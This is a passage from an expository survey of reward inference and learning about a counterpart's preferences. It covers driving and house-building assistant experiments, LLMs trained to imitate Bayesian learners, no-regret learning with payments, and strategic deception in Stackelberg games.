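In the first version's abstract, Swamy and colleagues concluded that with enough interaction data, "black box approaches eventually dominate". In the revised version, reward inference began ahead, and the black-box model caught up for most of the altered drivers but never overtook it for any of them. Swamy and colleagues gave the black-box model ideal data wherever they could, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain this result.

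Part of the explanation is that the reward learner's mistakes made up for its planner looking only a few steps ahead. Suppose that merging in front of the aggressive driver loses 6 points at the start and then gains 1 point per step on the open road. Over five steps the total is −1, so a planner with accurate predictions doesn't merge. The reward learner wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down. If it puts the initial loss at 3 points as a result, it computes a total of +2 and merges. Over 20 steps, merging actually earns 14 points, so a planner that looked that far ahead would have merged with either prediction.

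These numbers are invented, but the experiment showed this pattern with the aggressive driver. More data did not improve the black-box learner's results with that driver, because a more accurate prediction did not make merging the better choice for the short-sighted planner. In other cases the altered driver was slower or less forceful than the original, so merging ahead was easy and the reward learner earned the maximum from the start.

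The two versions also set different tasks. In the first, the learner starts behind the driver, wants to go fast, and does best by nudging the driver out of the lane. A black-box learner that collected its own data almost matched reward inference there, using about a hundred times as much data. It probably came this close because a fast car behind a slower one provokes strong reactions straight away. With no data, the learners facing the myopic driver drove into the car ahead, a disastrous result that still provided useful information. In the merging task, the learner can avoid provoking any reaction by waiting.

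Swamy and colleagues say they changed the task because, from behind, most wrong predictions still lead to the right plan, since nearly any prediction has the driver moving out of the way. They also say a black-box model would do very well there from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the hundredfold difference in data they had reported. They still expect black-box models to win in general, given enough data of the right kind. Their evidence for this comes from three of the seven altered drivers on the first task and none of the eight on the second.

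Most of the altered drivers still maximise a reward made of roughly the same features, so even these tests favour reward inference. The panicking driver follows a rule of thumb, which is the furthest from the assumptions of reward inference. In the first version, it was one of the drivers on which reward inference clearly lost.

In the last test, Swamy and colleagues took models trained on the original driver and used them with the altered ones. The reward model did better overall. With the myopic, bounded and panicking drivers, it earned even more reward than with the original driver, because all three are slower. The black-box model predicted badly once the cars' positions and speeds no longer resembled its training data. Both models performed as well as before with the lane-prediction and blind-spot protective drivers, which behave much like the original.

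Ng and Russell's argument for rewards concerned the same agent in a new environment. In this test the road stays the same and the driver changes, so it doesn't bear directly on their argument. The reward model could also easily score well, because it kept predicting that a merge would work and merges usually did. A car that always merged ahead, with no model of the driver, might also have passed much of the test.

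### Helping to build a house

In a game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, a person and an assistant build a house in a small Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The merging car chooses between two main plans, while this game has more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions per step, though most are invalid at any given moment. Placing or removing a block correctly earns both players 1 point, and a mistake, such as placing a block where there should be none, loses 1. Some help, like digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding decorations requires a lot.

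In the main comparison, a neural network stands in for the person. It imitates 18 recorded building sessions by five people and stays fixed while the assistant trains. The assistant then plays 1,000 games with houses it hasn't seen before.

PPO with a memory learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most blocks that an assistant places are wrong, so the main thing it learns from its rewards is to stop placing them. The shared reward also depends on what the person does, which adds noise. Laidlaw and colleagues tried removing the memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might then stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

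Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. It uses one neural network with a memory and four outputs, or "heads". One suggests actions for the assistant, and one estimates the total future reward. The other two are new. The first gives a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, and the second predicts the person's next action. To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a tree search, which simulates possible futures:

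1. Pick an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or that the network suggests and the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state, and average the reward over the predicted goals.
4. Repeat from the new state until the search reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, then use the network's estimate of future reward for everything after that.

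If the network gives a 70% chance that a location should contain stone and a 30% chance that it should be empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the assistant has a reason to act before it is certain. After each batch of games, training adjusts the four heads to match the actions the search preferred, the rewards that followed, the true house and what the person did.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | House built by assistant |
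|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … also rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … also with the extra training signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that AssistanceZero didn't win by using more computation during the test, but it did use more during training. Laidlaw and colleagues list 300 training rounds for PPO and 500 for AssistanceZero, with 16,384 game steps in each round, for totals of about 4.9 million and 8.2 million steps. AssistanceZero also ran 100 simulations to choose each action. The study doesn't report how either assistant performed after different amounts of training, so we can't tell whether PPO would catch up with more steps, or how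 many it would need.

AssistanceZero also learned from the true plan of each training house, which the basic PPO assistant never saw. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference between them, because Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training PPO to predict the house. The best version with this training built 2.8% of the house, compared with 7.2% without it. PPO did no search, so a better prediction of the house could not directly change its actions.

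Memory may matter more. Without it, AssistanceZero's contribution fell from about 25% of the house to roughly zero, presumably because it could no longer build up evidence about the goal. PPO with memory, however, did worse than the best PPO assistant, which had none.

AssistanceZero combines elements of all three approaches. Predicting the house is reward inference, since the house determines the reward. The network learns how behaviour relates to goals from millions of simulated steps in which the goal is known, rather than by inverting a formula for choice, so the simulated human's behaviour serves as the choice model. Predicting the person's next action is response prediction. The action and value heads resemble model-free learning, and during the test they were enough on their own. The comparison with PPO therefore shows that explicit prediction and planning helped in training, but not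 how much of the gain came from predicting the goal rather than the person's actions.

### Rewards and imitation as models of people

In the same study, Laidlaw and colleagues tested more directly how well a reward predicts real behaviour by comparing several models of the recorded builders. Each model was given the house the person was building, so none had to infer the reward, and the test measures only how well each model predicts a person's actions when the goal is known. Two models were trained purely to earn reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Others were trained to imitate the recordings. A third kind, piKL, searches for high reward but starts from the actions to which the imitation model gives high probability.

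| Model of the person | Cross entropy on people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation plus reward (piKL) | 2.0 | 75% |
| The people themselves | n/a | 80% |

The PPO model's score is very bad. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9. A house can be built efficiently in many orders, and a model that settles on one gives almost no probability to the others. The reward-only models also build much faster than people do.

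The imitation model predicted single actions best but built only half as much as people did in ten minutes, probably because its errors compounded. The piKL models, which add the reward to imitation, were slightly worse at predicting single actions, but their overall progress was far more realistic. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best across the full range of simulated people, and those trained with reward-only models worked worst. The model that best predicted the next action was therefore again not the most useful for training an assistant. These results are all based on recordings of five people.

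Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 participants test AssistanceZero, an assistant trained with a piKL model. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing the other wrong blocks after a person removed one or two.

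The human study shows that training against a simulated person can produce an assistant that helps real people. It doesn't compare the three approaches, because it had no PPO assistant and no assistant that predicted actions without predicting the goal.

### Language models and an exact Bayesian learner

When a task is small enough to calculate ideal reward inference exactly, researchers can measure how far a learner falls short of it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and is a best responder, always picking the flight with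 the highest weighted total. Excluding the traveller whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers.

The Bayesian learner starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and eliminates those whose preferences don't fit the choices so far. It then recommends the flight with the highest average reward. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants without feedback on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

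| Assistant | Correct after 1 round | Correct after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion), the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| People, on 48 of the travellers | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian learner's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |

Even the Bayesian learner can't always identify the traveller. Travellers make identical choices if one's weights are exactly twice the other's, which leaves 544 distinguishable kinds, but five choices among three flights can come out in only 3⁵ = 243 ways. Qiu and colleagues slightly overstate the Bayesian learner's accuracy when they call it the best that any system could achieve. The flight with the highest average reward isn't always the one the traveller is most likely to choose, for the same reason that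 a learner offering payments shouldn't plan with the average gap.

Untrained Gemma did no better after 30 rounds than after five, so the untrained language models weren't just learning slowly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, which summarizes the work, explains that without specific training, language models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

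The language models also had trouble using what they inferred. Gemma's direct flight recommendations were right 37% of the time. When Qiu and colleagues instead asked it to rate the traveller's preferences and calculated the best flight from its ratings, accuracy rose to 48%. Adding the Bayesian learner's conclusions about the traveller to Gemma's prompt raised the accuracy of flights calculated from its ratings to 62%, but Gemma's direct recommendations barely improved, to 38%.

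Training helped a great deal, and training on the Bayesian learner's guesses helped more than training on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. A plausible reason is that the guesses depend only on the evidence so far, whereas nobody could know the correct answer in the first round, so training on it doesn't teach a model how to use evidence. The trained models had practised on all 624 kinds of traveller, so their scores on flights don't show that they can handle unfamiliar preferences. However, they also improved on other tasks. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products.

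The ranking changed when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated travellers with 500 real people, who stated their preferences and chose flights. All the assistants did worse than with simulated travellers, because people's choices often didn't match their stated preferences. Untrained models did well from the start, since most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve over the rounds. The language models trained on the Bayesian learner's guesses did better than the learner itself.

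Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models cope better with noise, but the result reflects the best-response choice model at least as much. That model gives zero probability to any choice other than the best one, so a single careless choice permanently rules out a person's true preferences. A Bayesian learner with a quantal choice model would have been a fairer comparison.

The language models in this study are from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether this kind of training would also help larger models or models that reason in words before answering. The accuracies are therefore a poor guide to newer systems.

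### Inferring what a negotiator wants

Conversations reveal preferences less clearly than flight choices do. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) used recorded negotiations in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three goods, so there are six possible rankings. Their Bayesian learner uses a language model to score how well the conversation fits each ranking, converts the scores into updated probabilities, and picks an offer based on the sum of its own reward and the counterpart's expected reward. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the learner's probabilities and actions.

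The Brier score measures how accurate the beliefs were at 1,054 points in 150 conversations. It is the average squared difference between the six probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Bayesian learner scored 0.085, and the smaller model trained on it scored 0.114. Giving every ranking a probability of one sixth would score 0.139. A 70-billion-parameter model guided only by a prompt scored 0.194.

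The prompted model's score understates how much it can infer about the counterpart's preferences. Cui and Lin estimated its probabilities by asking it five times and counting the answers, which can easily produce false certainty. A learner that always puts all its probability on one ranking has to be right 58% of the time to match the score for giving every ranking equal probability, while random guessing is right 17% of the time. The prompted model also hadn't been trained on these negotiations, unlike the language model inside the Bayesian learner. So the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of Bayesian updating.

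The updating is also less Bayesian than in the flight task. At each turn, the language model scores the whole conversation rather than just the latest message, so earlier statements are counted again each time. Scoring one message at a time would avoid this, but it gave worse probabilities than a uniform distribution. The language model therefore combines most of the evidence itself.

To separate errors in belief from errors in action, Cui and Lin checked whether the trained model did what its own stated beliefs recommended. It did so in only 76 of 181 decisions (42%), and the proportion was the same whether or not its top-ranked belief was correct. They conclude that training transferred the ability to report beliefs better than the ability to act on them. The prompted model's probabilities were much worse, but it was better at predicting when people accept or reject an offer. These tests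 replayed recorded conversations, so they don't show which model would have negotiated better deals.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain with each other and gave some of them information about the other side's preferences. The informed models represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They responded to what the other side valued without asking for enough in return, and often got less for their concessions than the other side did. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than either side's preferences did. More accurate reward inference would do little to reduce such a negotiator's decision loss until the negotiator got better at using what it inferred.

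Inference is also harder in more complex negotiations. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a Bayesian learner that tracks how much the counterpart cares about each issue and which options it prefers. Its choice model assumes that the counterpart aims for a certain level of reward and gradually concedes. The number of possible rankings of the issues grows from 6 with three issues to about 3.6 million with ten, so an exact calculation like the one for flights soon becomes impractical.

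### Which samples the experiments count

A learner can use data gathered before it meets its counterpart and data from the counterpart itself, which is usually much harder to get. For example, a company can run millions of simulated games overnight, but a traveller won't tolerate 500 bad recommendations.

| Learner | Preparation | Data from the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference for merging | Choice of features and planning model | All of its training data |
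| AssistanceZero | 8.2 million steps with a simulated person | The game in progress |
| Bayesian learner for flights | A complete list of possible travellers | Five choices |
| Language models trained on its guesses | 6,240 practice conversations | Five choices |

Only the driving study shows how performance changes with the amount of training data, which is needed to estimate how many samples each approach requires. The tenfold difference it reports between reward inference and the black box is in the amount of data about the counterpart. This difference depends on the task, and was about a hundredfold in the first version. The flight study shows how performance changes over the rounds with one traveller, but it compares kinds of training using a fixed number of practice conversations. The training figure for AssistanceZero covers only preparation, so it does not show how many of a person's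 actions the assistant must see before it becomes useful.

The two explicit reward learners were prepared with assumptions rather than data, which makes their preparation easy to overlook. In the first merging test and the simulated flight task, the researchers also built the counterpart to fit those assumptions, so the results estimate how well reward inference can do at its best. The comparison did not include a black-box learner that had already trained on thousands of other drivers, as the ToMnet did with its simulated agents. Such a learner would also have started the merging task with useful assumptions.

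The experiments also measure different kinds of accuracy. Swamy and colleagues set the true reward weights, but they report the reward that the learner's car earned and not how close the inferred weights came to the true ones. A learner that merges well may have recovered the driver's reward, or it may have made an error that happens to suit its planner. Qiu and colleagues measure the accuracy of predicted choices, which in their task are also the assistant's decisions. Cui and Lin measure the model's beliefs and actions separately. They compare the actions with what people did and with what the model's beliefs implied, but they do not measure the deals that would have followed.

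## Counterparts that learn, change or mislead

Most of the methods so far assume that the counterpart always responds to a given action in the same way. But a new customer may still be finding out what they like, rangers may face a different poacher every night, and a negotiator who knows the other side is studying their responses may adjust them. In all these cases, the response depends on more than the learner's action and one fixed reward, and a learner that ignores this can reach the wrong conclusion however many responses it collects.

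### Responses that reflect past payments

Suppose the counterpart in the payment example must choose before it sees the current payment, so it relies on past rounds. It totals what each action would have earned so far, including payments, and takes the action with the larger total. The learner searches for the gap of 0.2 by bisection, as it would with a best responder, and offers each payment for 100 rounds.

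| Payment on B | Change in B's lead over 100 rounds | B's lead afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +30 | 30 | B |
| 0.25 | +5 | 35 | B |
| 0.125 | −7.5 | 27.5 | B |
| 0.0625 | −13.75 | 13.75 | B |

The learner concludes that the gap is below 0.0625, less than a third of its true value. The counterpart was still responding to the generous early payments.

Theorists usually describe learning counterparts by their *regret*, which is the total that the best fixed action would have earned minus what the counterpart actually earned. A counterpart is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the learner does. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method, applies the quantal response formula to each action's running total of rewards instead of its current reward. Such methods typically keep total regret over T rounds below C√T, for some constant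 C.

This guarantee barely constrains what the counterpart does in any particular round. If the counterpart takes B for 100 rounds at a payment of 0.5, then A for 100 rounds without payments, it ends up 30 ahead of always taking A and 20 ahead of always taking B, so its regret is −20. It could then take B for another 100 rounds without payments, giving up 0.2 each time, and its regret would still be negative. A learner watching those rounds would learn nothing reliable about the counterpart's reward.

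### Paying until the counterpart is indifferent

Zhang and colleagues, the source of the payment example, found a method that works with any no-regret counterpart. The learner puts a payment on every action and treats the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which the counterpart tries to maximize its reward plus payment and the learner sets payments to minimize that sum. Each payment must lie between 0 and 2, and the payments must average 1, so the learner can't pay nothing.

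Only the difference between the counterpart's rewards affects its choices, so they can be written as 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The learner's best payments in this game are 0.9 on A and 1.1 on B, which make each action worth 1 in total. With any other payments that average 1, one action is worth more than 1 and the counterpart can take it. The best payment on each action is therefore 1 minus the counterpart's reward for it, and a learner that finds these payments can calculate the reward from them.

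It can find them without knowing the reward in advance:

1. Start by paying 1 for each action.
2. Observe the probability with which the counterpart takes each action (or just the action it takes).
3. Lower each action's payment by η times that probability, then adjust the payments so that they again average 1 and stay between 0 and 2.
4. Repeat for T rounds, and average each action's payment over all of them.

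The step size η is √(m/T), where m is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With two actions and 20,000 rounds, η is 0.01, so each time the counterpart takes A, the learner moves 0.005 of payment from A to B.

The counterpart with running totals starts by taking A. After 20 rounds the payments are 0.9 and 1.1 and A is no longer better, but A's total is still ahead. The counterpart therefore keeps taking A for about another 20 rounds, until the payments are about 0.8 and 1.2. It then switches to B for about 40 rounds, which brings the payments back to 1 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The payments keep moving, but the delay that ruined the halving search cancels out in their averages, which settle at 0.9 and 1.1 and reveal the gap of 0.2.

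For no-regret counterparts in general, the argument starts with the learner's update rule, which is itself a no-regret method. The counterpart's average total therefore can't be much higher than 1, which is what it would have been if the learner had paid 0.9 and 1.1 throughout. Because the counterpart has little regret, neither action's value plus its average payment can be much higher than that average total. These two sums must add up to 2, so if neither is much above 1, neither is much below it. The average payments must therefore be close to 0.9 and 1.1.

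To learn every reward to within ε, the algorithm needs on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do this in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds. A counterpart that acts as if its rewards were slightly different loses a little in every round, and if the difference is below C/(2√T), the total loss stays within its allowed regret. The learner cannot distinguish it from a counterpart that really has those rewards. With two actions, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 2,500 rounds and the upper bound, ignoring constants, is 120,000. By comparison, the learner needed only seven offers to find a best responder's gap.

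The method is also expensive. In the running example, the learner pays about 1 per round and gets B, which it values at 1, only half the time, so it loses about 0.5 per round, or 10,000 over the 20,000 rounds. It would have to interact with the counterpart for a long time afterwards to recover the loss. If the learner knew beforehand that the gap was at most 0.4, it could make the payments add up to 0.4 instead of 2, and would earn about 0.3 per round while learning.

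### Signals and several agents

The halving search could still work if the learner could send the counterpart a signal, such as a coloured light, and the counterpart learned separately for each signal. The learner would show a new colour with each new payment, and the counterpart would start a fresh set of totals. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would take about log(1/ε) times as many rounds as their algorithm.

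They do need signals when there are several agents, because each agent's reward depends on what the others do. To learn one agent's rewards when the others play a particular combination of actions, the learner tells each of the others, by signal, which action to take and pays it 2 for complying. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that disobeys gives up at least 1, and a no-regret agent can do that at most C√T times for each signal. The learner gives the agent under study its own special signal and runs the single-agent algorithm on that agent. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions, which makes 27 separate problems for three agents with three actions each.

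Without the signals, an agent could build up large negative regret while the learner was studying the other agents, then behave arbitrarily when the learner got to it. The number of rounds still grows as 1/ε² times a power of the number of possible combinations.

Once the learner has estimated the agents' rewards, it can use payments to steer the agents towards an outcome it prefers, adding a little to each payment to allow for errors in its estimates. Its average result over T rounds approaches the best achievable one, but the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

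### Learning from a learner without paying it

An observer who can't intervene learns much less. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. If the service assumes only that the user is a no-regret learner, it can work out which option is best by guessing whatever the user chose last. These guesses lose hardly any more in total than the user's own choices. But the service can't learn how much better the best option is, because a user who has settled on it behaves the same whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.9.

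The observer can learn the sizes of the rewards from a different kind of learner, one that makes quantal choices based on an estimate of its own reward that gradually becomes correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can do this by counting how often the counterpart has taken each action so far and inverting the quantal formula. Suppose a counterpart with λ = 4 is indifferent for its first 100 rounds and then realises that it prefers A by 0.2. After 1,000 rounds it has taken A about 67% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.178. After 10,000 rounds the inferred gap is 0.198, because the first 100 rounds are now a much smaller share of the total. As with any quantal counterpart, the observer can infer the gap from the rate of mistakes if it knows λ.

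A learner that takes part in the game but can't make payments is in between. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, consider a learner that wants to do as well as a leader that commits to its best fixed strategy against a best-responding follower. Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that a learner who knows the counterpart's reward can get arbitrarily close to this against any no-regret counterpart, under mild conditions. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that a learner who doesn't know the reward can't guarantee this, even if it knows that the reward is one of two candidates. For any method the learner uses, some no-regret counterpart makes it fall short by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases. The learner could steer the counterpart successfully if it knew which reward was correct, so the failure comes from having to learn the reward.

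Zhang and colleagues cite this result to show how much difference payments make. But payments may not account for the whole contrast, because the two results also assume different things about regret. The payment algorithm relies on regret of at most C√T, while the impossibility proof allows a counterpart whose average regret shrinks arbitrarily slowly, which makes it easier for the counterpart to hide its reward.

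The learner can also succeed without payments if it knows something about how the counterpart learns. In the first of two cases given by Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, the counterpart has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have done better against the learner's last move. The direction of the shift reveals the better response, so halving works again. In the second, the learner knows the counterpart's update formula and step size. Suppose the counterpart uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and starts by choosing A and B equally often. If its probability of taking A is 55% after ten rounds without payments, the learner can compute the gap as ln(0.55/0.45) / (10 × 0.1) = 0.2. A learner with the wrong step size would get the wrong gap, just as one with the wrong λ does.

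Even with a good estimate, the learner shouldn't commit to exactly the strategy that looks best. That strategy usually leaves the counterpart indifferent between two responses, so a no-regret counterpart may choose the one that is bad for the learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar have the learner stay a safe distance from this point of indifference, which in the payment example means offering somewhat more than 0.2.

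### A new counterpart every round

A shop or a border post rarely deals with the same person twice. If each counterpart is a best responder with its own gap, the responses at a given payment show only what share of the population would accept it. A population of best responders whose gaps are spread around 0.2 in the right way responds exactly like one quantal counterpart with λ = 4. A learner who must offer everyone the same payment doesn't need to know which it is facing, because the best payment is 0.33 in both cases.

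In larger games, a learner can do very badly if it doesn't know which counterpart it has faced. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round. Earlier work assumed that the leader knows every type's reward. Here the leader knows neither the rewards nor how common each type is, and it sees only the followers' responses.

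In one constructed family of games, the leader earns something only if its commitment falls in one small region, where every type of follower gives the response the leader wants. Every commitment outside that region draws the same pattern of responses, so the leader can't tell which way to move. If writing down the followers' rewards takes L bits of precision, the region could be in on the order of 2^(2L) places, or about 2 × 10^19 for 32-bit numbers. The leader's total loss is of the same order, even with a small, fixed number of actions and types.

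Bollini and colleagues describe no-regret play as unattainable in this setting. A leader could still search every region given unlimited time, which no real leader has. With a single follower type, by contrast, the number of probes grows only polynomially with L if either player's number of actions is fixed.

The leader does far better if it learns each follower's type after the round, even though it still isn't told what that type wants. Rangers might identify a poacher they have caught, for example. The leader can then look for each type's best-response regions separately. Bollini and colleagues do this in stages:

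1. Estimate how common each type is, and set aside any type rarer than a threshold ε.
2. Find the borders of the best-response regions for the remaining types.
3. Discard the commitments that now look worse than the best by more than an amount proportional to ε.
4. Halve ε and start again with the commitments that are left.

The later stages need more rounds, but they use only commitments already known to be nearly as good as the best. Total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The total loss can still grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, as it can with one fixed follower.

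### Pretending to have another reward

A counterpart that knows the learner is studying it can profit by responding as if it had different preferences. Suppose a best responder with a gap of 0.2 acts as if its gap were 0.6 during the seven offers of a halving search. It refuses three offers it would otherwise accept, losing about 1.06 in total. The learner then settles on a payment just over 0.6. The counterpart gains 0.4 in every later round, so it recovers its losses within three rounds, while the learner earns 0.4 per round instead of 0.8.

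*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas. The poacher is equally likely to be a specialist, who mainly wants the wildlife in area 1, or a generalist, who values both areas equally.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger's reward | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
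| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known specialist, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 0 to the specialist, and a tiny adjustment to the patrols makes it attack area 1, which gives the ranger 0.5. Against a known generalist, the ranger should divide patrols equally, which earns 0. If the specialist responds like a generalist while the ranger is learning, the ranger divides patrols equally. The specialist then attacks area 1 for an average of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1, and the ranger gets 0. The generalist has no reason to pretend, so the ranger sees the same behaviour from both.

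The specialist could imitate only one other type, but Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower imitate any reward. In one of their games, the leader earns 1 if both players choose their first action and 0 otherwise. The follower's second action always earns it 0.1, while its first earns it 1 if the leader plays its second action and 0 if not. A leader that knows the follower's rewards plays its second action 10% of the time, just enough for the follower to choose its first, and earns 0.9. If the follower pretends its second action is always worth 1, the leader plays its own second action every time. The follower's reward then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the leader's falls to 0.

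Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin* reward, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The leader's maximin reward in the payment example is 0, so by the same logic the counterpart could hold out for a payment of almost 1.

A follower could mislead the leader by responding as badly as possible for the leader to every commitment except the one the follower wants. The leader might notice that no reward could explain such behaviour. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always get the same outcome by acting as if it had some consistent reward, and that it can compute a suitable one efficiently, so consistency tests such as Afriat's do not protect the leader from this deception.

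A counterpart may also want only to hide its reward. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) return to the radar whose observer probes it to reconstruct what it is optimising. Their radar deliberately chooses slightly worse responses to make that reconstruction inaccurate. They bound the probability that the radar fails to hide its objective when it has only noisy information about the probes, but leave open what happens if the observer knows about the hiding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) include the hiding in their model, a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the true objective and the other has to infer it while playing. The model assumes that the two sides' interests are completely opposed, which isn't true of drivers or most negotiators.

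A follower's deception can sometimes help the leader. Gan and colleagues point to a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation. The leader then feels safe committing to cooperate, and both players do better than if the follower had been honest.

### Replies to a strategic counterpart

The ranger can make lying unprofitable by planning for it. Gan and colleagues have the leader announce in advance a menu of strategies, one for each type it might identify. In the poaching example, the ranger still patrols area 1 three quarters of the time against an apparent specialist. Against an apparent generalist, it patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real generalist attacks area 2. The ranger then gets −0.005 instead of 0, which is a small loss. But a specialist posing as a generalist must now attack area 2 as well, and earns ½ × 1/3 + ½ × (−1) = −1/3,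 which is less than the 0 it gets by being honest. The ranger earns 0.2475 on average, compared with 0 if it ignored deception and 0.25 if all poachers were honest.

To do this, the ranger needs a list of possible types and their probabilities. Finding even an approximately best menu is also computationally hard in general. The problem becomes tractable if the menu may include random choices between strategies and must make honesty the best choice for every type.

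Another reply relies on impatience. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, 2022) consider a follower that discounts the future by a factor γ per round and a leader that waits D rounds before acting on anything it observes. A lie told today can then benefit the follower only from D rounds later. If no round is worth more than 1, the most it can gain is

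γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

so the follower never gives up more than this amount to mislead the leader. For γ = 0.9, a delay of 51 rounds keeps the figure below 0.05. In the payment example, any offer more than 0.05 away from the counterpart's gap would then get an honest response. A more patient counterpart with γ = 0.99 requires a delay of 757 rounds, and one that doesn't discount the future at all can't be managed this way.

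Learning can be worthless when the counterpart is equally patient. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, start from a well-known result about a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer. If the buyer's private valuation never changes and the seller announces in advance how its prices will react to the buyer's choices, no pricing plan earns more than charging the best single price every time.

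The payment example is the same problem with the roles of buyer and seller reversed. If the counterpart was honest and its gap was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, it was worth offering just over 0.1 first when at least four rounds remained. But a patient counterpart with a gap of 0.1 will refuse that offer if refusing gets it 0.3 in every later round. The learner then loses 0.7 in the first round and learns nothing, so it would have done better to offer 0.3 from the start.

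Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception. They show that if followers' rewards are drawn at random and no leader action is always best, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches one as the number of possible types grows. Even a small change to the pricing problem can make learning profitable. Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96, but the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best fixed policy is to choose randomly between 22 and 61 so that the price averages 35, which earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can earn 26.2 per round by charging 61 first and switching to the random price only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a valuation of 96 accepts 61 in both rounds because this gains it 70 in total, while refusing first would gain it only 61.

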